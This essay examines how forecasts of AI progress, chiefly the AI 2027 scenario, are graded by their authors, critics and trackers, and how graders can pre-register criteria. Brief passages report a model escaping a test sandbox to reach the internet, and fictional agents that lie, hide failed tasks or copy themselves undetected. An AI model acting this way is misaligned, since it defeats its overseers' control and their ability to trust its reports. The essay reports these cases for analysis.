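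Alexander's verdict on Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like", is close to a self-grading. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that "He got it all right", then immediately qualified this with "Okay, not literally all". Besides the date of the chip controls, he listed two errors. The post predicted that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in late 2022, and it predicted a rise in AI propaganda that hadn't happened.

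Alexander was a volunteer on the new scenario and was writing to launch it. He gave no count of the post's claims, so "all right" isn't a success rate. His main argument was that a reader who didn't check the date could take the post for a garbled but reasonable history of the past four years. That is impressive for a post that predates ChatGPT, but hindsight bias is strongest in this kind of comparison, because someone who knows the history will match each loose passage to the event it resembles and may not notice the passages that resemble nothing. People at OpenAI and Anthropic had told Kokotajlo in 2021 that the post seemed about right, so it was probably less surprising to insiders than it looks now.

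### Bias or better knowledge

An author who says "that isn't what we meant" may be right or may be rationalising, and readers can sometimes tell which from the original text. One reader of the February grading gave the claim about frequent model updates a B or B− because he had taken it to mean that a company would retrain its model every day or week. One of the team answered that the scenario describes that kind of continuous learning in early 2027, so the sentence about late 2025 couldn't have meant it. Anyone can check this in the scenario. The footnote about prompted behaviour is evidence of the same kind. No such evidence shows that Slack and Teams were incidental to the claim about employees, so readers have to take the team's word for it.

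Authors who accurately remember what they meant should sometimes have to admit that a prediction came true as worded but not as intended. In the AI 2027 gradings, nearly every appeal to meaning favours the scenario: the spirit of the Slack prediction, the limits on what Agent-1 was supposed to be great at, and the wish for a better measure of salience. The team's concessions, such as the one about the size of the lead, mostly come from facts that leave no room for interpretation. Cotra's mathematics paper is the clearest case of an author using the spirit of a claim against her own forecast. These cases are too few to prove that authors interpret their predictions in their own favour, but they point in that direction.

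Outsiders can also supply facts and see whether the forecaster changes the grade. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a LessWrong user gave letter grades to a long list of their own predictions. One was that somebody who had called themselves a rationalist or an effective altruist would commit a serious crime to halt progress at an AI company. The forecaster gave this an A because of the Zizians, a violent fringe group with roots among the rationalists. Commenters replied that the victims were a landlord, the parents of a member and a Border Patrol officer, and that nobody had been trying to stop an AI company. The forecaster then cut the grade to D+. The A had been based on a striking resemblance between some of the prediction's details and the news, not on private knowledge of what the prediction meant.

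If the facts are agreed and only the meaning is in dispute, a grader could test whether forecasters grade themselves higher because they know what they meant or because they are lenient. AI 2027's writers could each privately write down what "like employees" was supposed to mean, without discussing how 2025 turned out. If their answers differed, the team would have no shared intention to appeal to. If they agreed, outsiders could grade the claim again using that explanation. Armstrong's test would have been better if his volunteers had graded the 172 statements a second time, seeing Kurzweil's definitions but not his verdicts. A large move towards Kurzweil's 86% would have meant that he mostly knew better what he had meant, while a small one would have pointed to lenient grading.

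## How critics, supporters and trackers grade

Outsiders have less at stake than the AI 2027 team when they grade the scenario, but few of them are neutral. Some had already called it a fantasy in print, some had worked on its background research, and others began tracking it because it worried them. They also disagree about what the team predicted, including what the year in the title means.

### The year in the title

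In a note added to the scenario on November 22, 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI and that their medians were "somewhat longer". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any mental work as well as people can. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. They come apart when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as in this invented example:

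| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | |

The mode is 2027, but the median is late 2029. This forecaster would name 2027 if she had to pick one year, yet she thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year.

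On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model of AI progress with later dates, and newspapers reported a delay. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The headline of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) also presented the delay as good news. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* put the delay at about three years and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

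On January 27 the AI Futures Project replied that the articles had compared an old mode with new figures based on medians. Several had also mistaken the forecast on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

The comparison was wrong, but "about three years" was close to the real change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Those are delays of about 2.5 and 3.5 years if a bare year means the middle of that year, as in the team's own graph. The Independent's dates for superintelligence, late 2027 and 2034, are more than six years apart. Implying that the team had been confident about 2027 was a more serious error. The team accused the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror of this, but not the Independent, which had correctly called 2027 the most likely year. Part of the delay was soon reversed.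 In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026).

The team had disclosed its later medians from the start. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and a footnote gave the medians. He suggested treating the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that the team saw roughly a one in five chance of things going that fast. But he also wrote that the team had kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, which covers most of the time the team spent writing.

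In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), the programmer Taylor Lunt complained that the presentation made guesses look like rigorous forecasts. Lifland replied that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer or taken the time to move the story to a later year. Kokotajlo pointed out that the team had moved the footnote up to the title because of this kind of criticism. Lunt found that funny because the footnote was so easy to miss, but he granted that the team hadn't misrepresented anything.

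The presentation invited the strict reading. Most people who see a year in the title and chapters that run month by month will assume that the team expects these things to happen in that year, and few will open a footnote. A newspaper reader isn't to blame for that mistake, but anyone grading the forecast has to read the footnotes and should then grade 2027 as a date to which the team gave perhaps a 20% chance.

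This reading also limits what the team can claim. If the scenario was faster than the team expected, a pace multiplier somewhat below 1 doesn't count against the team, at least for the story as a whole. But if superintelligence arrived on the scenario's schedule, the team couldn't claim to have predicted it, only to have taken the possibility more seriously than most people.

### Gary Marcus

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, read the title of *AI 2027* strictly. After Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that his estimate was around 2030, Marcus published *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, which summarised the scenario as one in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. Marcus added that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. That overstates the agreement, because a median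 of about 2030 puts the chance of AGI this decade close to even.

Marcus had reason to know that 2027 wasn't a confident prediction. In his first essay on the scenario, *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (spring 2025), he noted that only one of the three forecasts in its appendix gave superhuman coding at least a 50% chance by 2027. He also calls the scenario a work of fiction made to look like science, and says that vivid stories lead people to overestimate how likely they are. He thinks the team doesn't explain how each AI system leads to a better one, and relies instead on synthetic data and "neuralese" (a way for an AI to think in numbers instead of words). And he thinks that frightening people about imminent AGI helps AI companies raise money, which speeds up the race that the team wants to slow down.

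Marcus's main argument about probability is that the story needs eight things to happen, and if each has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He says that he assumes independence for simplicity, but the result is so small mostly because of that assumption. He also argues that every later step rests on the first one, and if so, the later steps become likelier once the first has happened. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the total is 0.05 × 0.6⁷, or about 0.14%, roughly 36 million times larger.

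Either figure is the probability of one exact story. Any detailed account of the next ten years, even a dull one, would have a tiny probability when calculated this way. People want to know how likely AI is to escape human control by any route, and they can't learn that from the probability of one route.

Marcus went through the scenario passage by passage but could grade little of it, because most of its dates were still ahead. He accepted the prediction of stumbling agents in mid-2025, since he thought they "kinda sorta" existed already. He doubted the next chapter, in which the company has a model that is great at helping with AI research by late 2025. He restated this as requiring "reliable AI agents that truly advance AI research" and asked whether agents would have overcome their tendency to make errors by then.

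Marcus was probably right that no reliable AI researcher would exist by the end of 2025, but the scenario's team hadn't predicted one. In the scenario, Agent-1 is still bad at simple tasks that take a long time in early 2026, and resembles "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Marcus's own forecast, that systems like Agent-1 would most likely remain demos under repair for years, did badly for programming. Within months, programmers were paying heavily for Claude Code.

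Marcus has also graded himself. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, or 94%, the same rate that Kurzweil gave himself in January 2010. Some of the results he lists are easy to check, such as his report that no system solved more than four of the tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet. Others depend on his own judgement, such as his claims that GPT-5 was underwhelming, that the economics look dubious, and that "many would agree" about diminishing returns. A supporter of AI 2027 could object to "many would agree" just as Marcus would object to the scenario's "many companies find ways to fit AI agents into their workflows".

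### A sceptic's predictions for 2027

Unlike most critics, Lunt published his own forecasts for the end of 2027, explaining that gloating wouldn't count unless he had registered a prediction. He predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the hype-driven scariness of 2025. He also predicts that AI won't be meaningfully improving itself, that language models will still make basic mistakes that a five-year-old wouldn't, and that AI won't produce important scientific breakthroughs, "except by accident".

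Several of these predictions have the faults that people find in AI 2027. The exception for hype lets a grader dismiss almost any alarming event. The prediction about five-year-olds can hardly fail, because a single silly answer from a chatbot in December 2027 would confirm it. Almost any discovery made with an AI's help could count as an accident, since AI systems produce their answers partly at random.

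A commenter who largely agreed with Lunt called some of his predictions "ill-formed", and Lunt gave some of his criteria only in reply. He had predicted that AI still wouldn't be able to drive well enough for car owners to stop driving themselves. The commenter thought that it already could and that regulation was the main obstacle. Lunt, who is Canadian, asked whether it could do so in a blizzard at night, a condition the prediction hadn't included. When the commenter mentioned a mathematician who had solved an open problem with an AI's help, Lunt said he would credit the AI only if it had done the work by itself.

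Lunt's more specific predictions are easier to grade. He expects that language models will keep reasoning in text instead of neuralese, that the market for AI companions will at least double, and that no Chinese spies will steal an American company's model. These predictions still need a source or a baseline, but two people who disagree about AI could probably agree on whether they came true.

Even a good score for Lunt would be weak evidence against the team, since Lifland told him that he agreed with most of the list in the median case. If the team gave the scenario's dramatic events a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gave them 1%, seeing them happen would multiply the odds in favour of the team by 20. A quiet 2027 would multiply the odds in favour of the sceptic by only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, which is far too little to refute the team's view.

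### Matching passages to events

FutureSearch's forecasters were the most cautious contributors to the scenario's timeline research, with a median forecast of 2032 for superhuman coders. The FutureSearch reviewer remembers finding the story farfetched, but a year later FutureSearch describes many of the scenario's predictions as "scarily close to our reality". The reviewer admits that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they came, and asks readers to compare the passages with the news.

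In the scenario's chapter on May 2027, the leading company's contract with the Department of Defense requires security clearances. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners and people with suspect political views, as well as "AI safety sympathizers", who it fears will become whistleblowers. FutureSearch matches this to February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model Claude, and a federal judge later blocked the designation.

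In both the scenario and reality, the national security establishment treats concern about AI safety as a sort of disloyalty, but nearly everything else is different. In the scenario, individual employees lose their jobs because someone might leak, and the government and the leading company grow closer. In reality, a whole company lost its government work because it openly refused a demand, and it was fighting the government in court. Nobody who read the May 2027 chapter in April 2025 would have inferred that the Pentagon would blacklist an AI company. FutureSearch acknowledges some of this, and notes that OpenAI, which accepted the terms, behaved more like the company in the scenario.

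A grader can test a match like this by asking whether the opposite event would have matched too. In this case it did. FutureSearch also counts the $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, as a match for a passage in which the Department of Defense begins contracting the leading company directly. So the government hiring Anthropic and the government banning Anthropic both support the scenario. (FutureSearch places the contracting passage in early 2026, but it belongs to the chapter on late 2026, so even that match is more than a year off.)

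A better match is the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the US government powers over private industry. In the scenario, the government threatens to use it to consolidate computing resources. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the same law, though to make the company remove restrictions on its AI. Few people would have guessed which law the government would threaten to use, so a specific match like this is stronger evidence than a similar mood.

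FutureSearch moved its median by only one year, to 2031, and the reviewer counted China's near-absence from the past year's events against the scenario.

### The 53-claim tracker

The AI 2027 Tracker follows a fixed set of 53 claims, which keeps it from focusing on striking passages and neglecting the rest of the scenario. Its maker, who works on AI adoption in Hamburg and has no connection with the AI 2027 team, gives each claim a page with evidence on both sides and the reasons for its status. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and he approves the changes. He asks readers to tell him where he has been too generous or too harsh.

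In spring 2026 he reported 14 claims as confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. He summed this up as 27 of 53, or 51%, being confirmed, ahead or on track. Other ways of counting the same statuses give very different totals:

| How the grader counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed claims succeed | 14/53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead and on track succeed | 27/53 | 51% |
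| The same, leaving out claims that aren't testable yet | 27/44 | 61% |
| The same, with half credit for emerging claims | 33.5/44 | 76% |
| The same, leaving out emerging claims as well | 27/31 | 87% |

Much of the spread comes from the "emerging" label. A claim needs explicit evidence to move beyond it, so a quarter of the claims have some signs in their favour but not enough to settle them. The label also doesn't show when a claim was due. Weak signs a few months after a 2025 deadline mean that a claim is probably failing, but the same signs mean that a claim due in 2027 is doing well.

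A claim about 2027 can be "on track" in 2026 and still fail, so that status isn't a success yet either. None of the six statuses means that a claim was wrong, and even the worst, "behind", implies that the event is still coming. The team's claim that the leading company would be 3–9 months ahead of its rivals would be hard to place on this scale, because the race turned out to be closer, not slower. The tracker can at least record a delay, which the one with the "100% accuracy" score mostly couldn't.

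The maker wrote that his result was broadly in line with the AI Futures Project's 65%, but the 65% measures speed and his 51% is a share of claims. His result also isn't independent of the team's, because he uses their grading as one of his reference points.

He noticed that most of the capability predictions are running behind schedule, while several about security and government are ahead of it. Risks therefore seem to be arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. That would be an important finding, but one of its two main examples depends on which of the scenario's AIs the grader compares with a real one.

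### Is Claude Mythos Preview Agent-1 or Agent-2?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, researchers told the model to try to break out of a restricted environment. It did, gained internet access, and emailed a researcher. The tracker's maker counts this hacking ability as the arrival of Agent-2, which the scenario introduces in January 2027, and so considers it about a year early.

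In the scenario, however, an earlier AI, Agent-1, already becomes "a good hacker" in late 2025, because the training that teaches it to write code and browse the web also teaches it to break into systems. Anthropic similarly explained Mythos's abilities as a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning. If Mythos is Agent-1, it came about four months late. FutureSearch compares Mythos with both agents in the same review.

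| Feature in the scenario | Agent and date | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to hack as a by-product of learning to code | Agent-1, late 2025 | Yes, according to Anthropic | About four months late |
| Hacks nearly as well as the best humans, in thousands of copies | Agent-2, February 2027 | Plausibly, on Anthropic's evidence | About ten months early |
| Could break into servers, copy itself and survive undetected | Agent-2, January 2027 | Not yet, in FutureSearch's view | Open |
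| The company keeps it from the public | Agent-2, January 2027 | Partly, since about 40 organisations have access | About nine months early |

The first two rows differ by more than a year, which is longer than most of the delays that graders have argued about. The first row may also be too harsh, because an earlier model may already have been a good hacker. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a web page that compares the scenario with published safety tests, matches Agent-2's hacking to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos.

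The same page assigns deception to Agent-4, a much later system, so evidence of deception in Opus 4.6 looks very early. But Agent-1 already lies in a few rigged demonstrations and hides evidence that it failed a task in the scenario's chapter on late 2025. When a trait grows gradually over several fictional models, it will look ahead of schedule if a grader compares reality with the last of them, but on time or late if the comparison is with the first.

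Release dates cause similar trouble. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading asked the team when Agent-0 and Agent-1 had come out, because the scenario's text and its website's side panel didn't make this clear. The scenario mostly dates a model from when the company has it, while outsiders usually learn of a real model when the company announces it. Comparing these dates therefore makes real progress look slightly later than it was.

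The fairest approach is to grade each feature separately and give no verdict on which agent Mythos "is". Reality was probably most of a year ahead of the scenario on finding vulnerabilities, although the evidence comes mainly from the company that built the model. There had been no case yet of Mythos copying itself and surviving undetected. Agent-2 also triples the speed of its company's research, and FutureSearch doesn't claim that Mythos did this for Anthropic. "About a year early" is therefore a reasonable grade for finding vulnerabilities but not for the whole agent.

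FutureSearch's quotations make the match look closer than it is. Its review quotes the scenario as saying "Model kept internal; knowledge limited to elite silo", but those words don't appear in the chapter. In the chapter, knowledge of Agent-2's full abilities is limited to the project team, the company's leaders, some officials and many Chinese spies, whereas Anthropic published a detailed report on what Mythos could do.

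### The same evidence, judged twice

Biased assimilation is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it agrees with what one already believes. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper chose 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies the psychologists had invented, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The psychologists swapped the results between students, so that each method supported each conclusion equally often.

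The students rated the study that supported their views as better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, they reported holding those views more strongly, even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

Later work supports the first finding better than the second. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues again found that people rated agreeable evidence more highly. Views had moved further apart according to people's own reports of how much they had changed, but not according to measurements of their attitudes before and after. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found that people on both sides tended to shift their views slightly towards whatever evidence they read. Opposing graders may therefore both learn from events, but they are still likely to disagree about which evidence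 is good.

It can be reasonable to judge evidence by one's prior beliefs. A physicist who hears that something has travelled faster than light should suspect the measurement. Graders of dated claims have less reason to do this. Whether people used agents through Slack in 2025 doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is near, so a grader's view about superintelligence shouldn't affect the answer.

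The gradings of 2025 show a similar pattern, though these experiments weren't about AI. Newport describes ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu, and treats failures like this as proof that the hype about agents was wrong. Marcus lists unreliable agents among the outcomes that confirmed his predictions. The AI 2027 team counts them in favour of its paragraph on stumbling agents. All three are right that agents were unreliable, but each takes this as support for a different view of where AI is going.

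In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried to remove the bias. They succeeded by telling people to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible made little difference.

### Signs of motivated grading

Graders of AI 2027 can ask themselves whether they would give the same verdict if someone from the other camp had written the sentence. Marcus could ask whether he would accept "many would agree" as evidence for a prediction by Kokotajlo. Lunt could ask whether he would let the AI 2027 team add a blizzard to one of its claims after the fact. FutureSearch could ask whether it would be impressed if a sceptic's story about firing employees resembled the later blacklisting of a company.

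Paraphrase is often the easiest sign to spot, because anyone can compare it with the original. People on every side have reworded claims in ways that favored the verdict they then gave. Marcus described Agent-1 as more reliable than the scenario does, which made it easier to doubt, and FutureSearch shortened the passage on Agent-2 until it fitted Mythos. The Independent did this to Marcus as well, reporting that he had called the whole narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" when he had said that of the scenario's account of how Agent-3 comes about.

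Another sign is that a grader always treats lateness the same way. A supporter who labels every miss "behind" will never find a prediction false. Critics can do the opposite and treat a late prediction as a false one. Marcus wrote that the scenario had been postponed, which suggests it might still happen, but in the same article he concluded that AGI "never was" coming during Trump's second term. That conclusion is itself a forecast about a date more than two years away when he wrote, and he gave it no probability. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) mocked the shifting date by running 2027, 2028 and 2030 together in its heading, though it also included its own staff among the offenders.

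It is a good sign when graders concede something that weakens their own case. The tracker's maker wants to create a sense of urgency, and he still reported that most of the capability predictions were late. Marcus's concession about stumbling agents tells us less about his fairness, because he thought that they already existed and that they supported his doubts. It also helps to grade several camps at once, and *2025 in AI predictions* gives short verdicts on predictions from both enthusiasts and sceptics. It marked Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "mostly false". A grader who only wanted Musk to be wrong could have stopped there, but it added that the forecast was hard to evaluate because AI is so much better at some tasks than at others.

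## Writing the criteria before the outcome

A grader who knows what happened can usually find a reading of a loose claim that gives the verdict she wants. She has much less room to do this if someone wrote the resolution criteria before the outcome was known. Medical researchers call this pre-registration. Before they test a drug, they announce which measure of health it should improve, so that they can't look at twenty measures afterwards and report only the one that improved.

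Nobody pre-registered criteria for the whole of AI 2027, but people have done so in several ways for parts of it and for other AI forecasts.

### Footnotes and companion questions

The AI 2027 team wrote its criteria in advance as numbers, many of them in footnotes. One prediction that can't be checked yet is that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's regular poll in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by this figure in a reply to critics, where they argued that the percentage would be hard to raise, since climate change had got 1% the month before.

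This is much easier to grade than a prediction that the public won't be very worried, but the grader still has to decide how to score a result of 1%, which would make the team right that concern is limited and wrong about the number. Gallup also repeats the question, so the grader has to choose a month or an average. That choice already mattered in 2025. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave 1% as the share who named computers or technology in December, while the organisers of a forecasting survey settled on about 0.6% for the end of the year.

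Somebody else can also write the criteria, as forecasting questions based on the scenario. On Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, the creator turned several of the scenario's claims into markets and added rules as traders asked for them. The creator took "Late 2026" to mean the end of the year, and took the scenario's forecast of $45 billion in revenue for the leading company to mean total revenue from January 1 to December 31, rather than annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The two can differ widely in a growing company. If annualised revenue climbs evenly from $20 billion in January to $70 billion in December, the company takes in about $45 billion over the year, so it only just meets the forecast under the creator's rule but would far exceed it if annualised revenue counted.

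The creator of the companion questions refused to write any that nobody could resolve accurately, such as whether OpenAI has a secret model that speeds up its research. This is sensible for a market, but it leaves out the claim that the rest of the scenario depends on. These questions can show only how well the team forecast revenue, chips and public mood.

Scenario writers can commission forecasting questions themselves. One group published two scenarios about gentler paths for AI, one built on narrow tools and the other on decentralised, defensive technology, and worked with Metaculus on questions about the milestones in each. The group offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments, which gives people a reason to find flaws in the questions early.

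### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest, a project that Lifland co-founded, went further and wrote survey questions without a scenario. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (AI Digest, 2025) reports that 421 people answered the survey, which was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Five of the eleven questions were about benchmarks, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, one about revenue and one about the Gallup poll. Epoch AI describes the survey's subject as something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI speeds up AI research and dangers follow.

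Besides SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, the survey covered RE-Bench, Cybench and FrontierMath. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning problems scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert gets 1. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems.

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
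|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on real-world outcomes, where they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Some had guessed that companies wouldn't want to publish high scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark.

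A grader could reach these conclusions in an afternoon, with little argument about what the forecasters meant. But the survey did little to settle who is right about AI. Half the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and those respondents scored about as well as the rest. Epoch AI notes that people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean for the real world. Exact criteria help settle that disagreement only if someone asks questions on which the two camps expect different answers.

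OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Anyone who answered in January had a much easier question than someone who had answered in December, so the organisers kept the two groups apart. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall and 8th of the 138 who had answered before o3.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new survey, which added questions about how much AI speeds up AI research. Manifold runs matching markets on some of the questions.

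### Bets and prizes

A bet needs criteria because one side will have to pay. On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

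They considered several ways such a bet can go wrong. AI counts as able to do a task if it could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. The mathematics task requires AI to convert published proofs into a form that software can check. After a mathematician complained about this task, they changed it so that AI has to convert 20 out of 20 papers that rely only on results already in the software's libraries.

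Other tasks are still loosely defined. The AI has to write "Pulitzer-caliber" books and "Oscar-caliber" screenplays and make "Nobel-caliber" discoveries, and a panel of judges with broad discretion will decide what those terms mean. Only seven tasks remain without these three, so Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of them, and the vaguest criteria in the bet could decide the result.

At these stakes, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than 20/22, or 91%. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But both men have pledged to donate the money whoever wins, so a loss only changes which charity receives it. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's beliefs than they would be if he could lose $20,000 that he would otherwise keep.

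The AI 2027 team confirmed two bets within weeks of publication. In the first, Diego Basch gets $100 if there is no superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and pays $100 if there is. In the second, Jan Kulveit pays $800 if, by April 2028, the new scenario has proved as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 post, and receives $100 if it hasn't. The team should take the second bet if it thinks its chance of winning is above 100/900, or 11%. The person who announced this bet on the team's blog called the odds "criminal" and thought the team was giving its money away.

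The two sides of the Kulveit bet named possible judges, including Tetlock and the three best AIs at the time, but neither side wrote down how to measure the accuracy of a story.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also noticed that most of the bets people offered amounted to the same question, whether AI would start rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028, so winning ten would be no more impressive than winning one. They asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if AI did start improving itself, because those could also test the later chapters.

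The team's prize for rival scenarios could supply some of the competing forecasts that graders lack. Yitzi soon wrote a scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the takeoff into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could happen, and that such shocks are partly why their medians were later than 2027.

### Saying what would change the verdict

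A grader who starts late can still pre-register the evidence that would change her mind. In mid-2026 someone did this in a scorecard for "Situational Awareness", a June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. The scorecard rated three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and left two to grade later.

The grader marked as wrong the prediction that freely available models would fade while the leading American companies kept their methods secret. By the scorecard's estimate, Chinese models that anyone can download were only three to six months behind the best. The grader promised to reopen the question if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. A commenter objected that the very best models were still proprietary, so the prediction was a miss but not a clear one.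 The grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge, but had said in advance that claims would be graded by what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, not by the reading easiest to defend afterwards.

A condition like this would have helped with another claim in the essay, that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March, an earlier grader called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because the most generous estimate was $60 billion. Someone pointed out that the deadline was still months away. In August, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* that OpenAI was above $40 billion. Together they had passed $100 billion, at most a few weeks late. Whether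 that is a hit depends on whether the claim allows adding companies together, which nobody had settled beforehand.

### Clusters of narrow questions

No single measure captures a broad claim, so Tetlock and colleagues recommend using several. In 2020 he and J. Peter Scoblic proposed applying this approach to scenarios. An analyst describes several possible futures and writes a cluster of narrow questions for each. The early answers would indicate which future is arriving.

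The analyst has to choose questions whose answers would help distinguish between the possible futures. Suppose she gives a broad claim a 40% chance of being true and a narrow question a 50% chance of resolving yes. If a yes would raise her estimate for the claim to 60% and a no would lower it to 20%, the question is useful. If the answers would move her estimate only to 42% or 38%, it is nearly useless. One simple measure of usefulness is the average squared change in her estimate, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for the first question and 0.02² = 0.0004 for the second, a hundredfold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with choosing questions this way between May 2022 and October 2023, including a set about AI, and calculated the value of the information each would provide.

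A cluster of questions also needs a rule for combining the answers, written before the outcome is known. Without one, if three of five answers are yes, a supporter can call the broad claim mostly true while a critic points to the other two. The rule can be as simple as "at least four of five". The Marcus–Brundage bet, for example, uses a threshold of eight out of ten.

### Junior software engineers in late 2026

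People can still pre-register criteria for a claim in the scenario's chapter on late 2026, because the year isn't over. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil", that the AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches, and that people who know how to manage teams of AIs and check their work are "making a killing".

These are three claims, about jobs, AI's abilities and high earners, and each needs its own rule. Here is one way of making the claim about jobs precise:

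| Step | Choice |
|---|---|
| Isolate the claim | The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil |
| Name the quantity | Number of American software developers aged 22–25 in work |
| Name the source | Payroll records from the company ADP, as published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab |
| Set a threshold | At least 10% below the starting value |
| Set a date | December 2026 |
| Fix the starting value | April 2025, from the same edition of the data |
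| Add a probability | For example, 40% |
| Plan for a missing source | Use the government's monthly household survey, and annul the question if that can't separate the age group |
| Name who decides | Someone who has neither published a view on AI 2027 nor bet on the question |

All of these choices are debatable. A 35-year-old who has just become an engineer is junior too, and freelancers don't appear on a payroll. Turmoil might also mean that people change jobs constantly, or that a few graduates get enormous offers while the rest get none, even if the total doesn't fall. The source covers only the United States, which is a reasonable guess about the story's setting.

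The AI Futures Project's working estimate is that progress is running at 75% of the scenario's pace, which would move events due at the end of 2026 to around August 2027. A grader who plans to count such a delayed event as a hit should say so now.

The choice of quantity and starting value matters even more, as three versions of the claim show.

**Headcount.** *By December 2026, there are at least 10% fewer American software developers aged 22–25 on ADP's payrolls than in April 2025.* The post *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* uses the Stanford data to show that this group has shrunk 19% from its peak in late 2022, while every age group over 30 has grown. But that peak was more than two years before the scenario came out, and in August 2025 the Stanford researchers had already reported a fall of nearly 20% by that July. These figures give no sign of a further fall since April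 2025, so the claim is failing on this version, though it would be passing if the grader counted from 2022.

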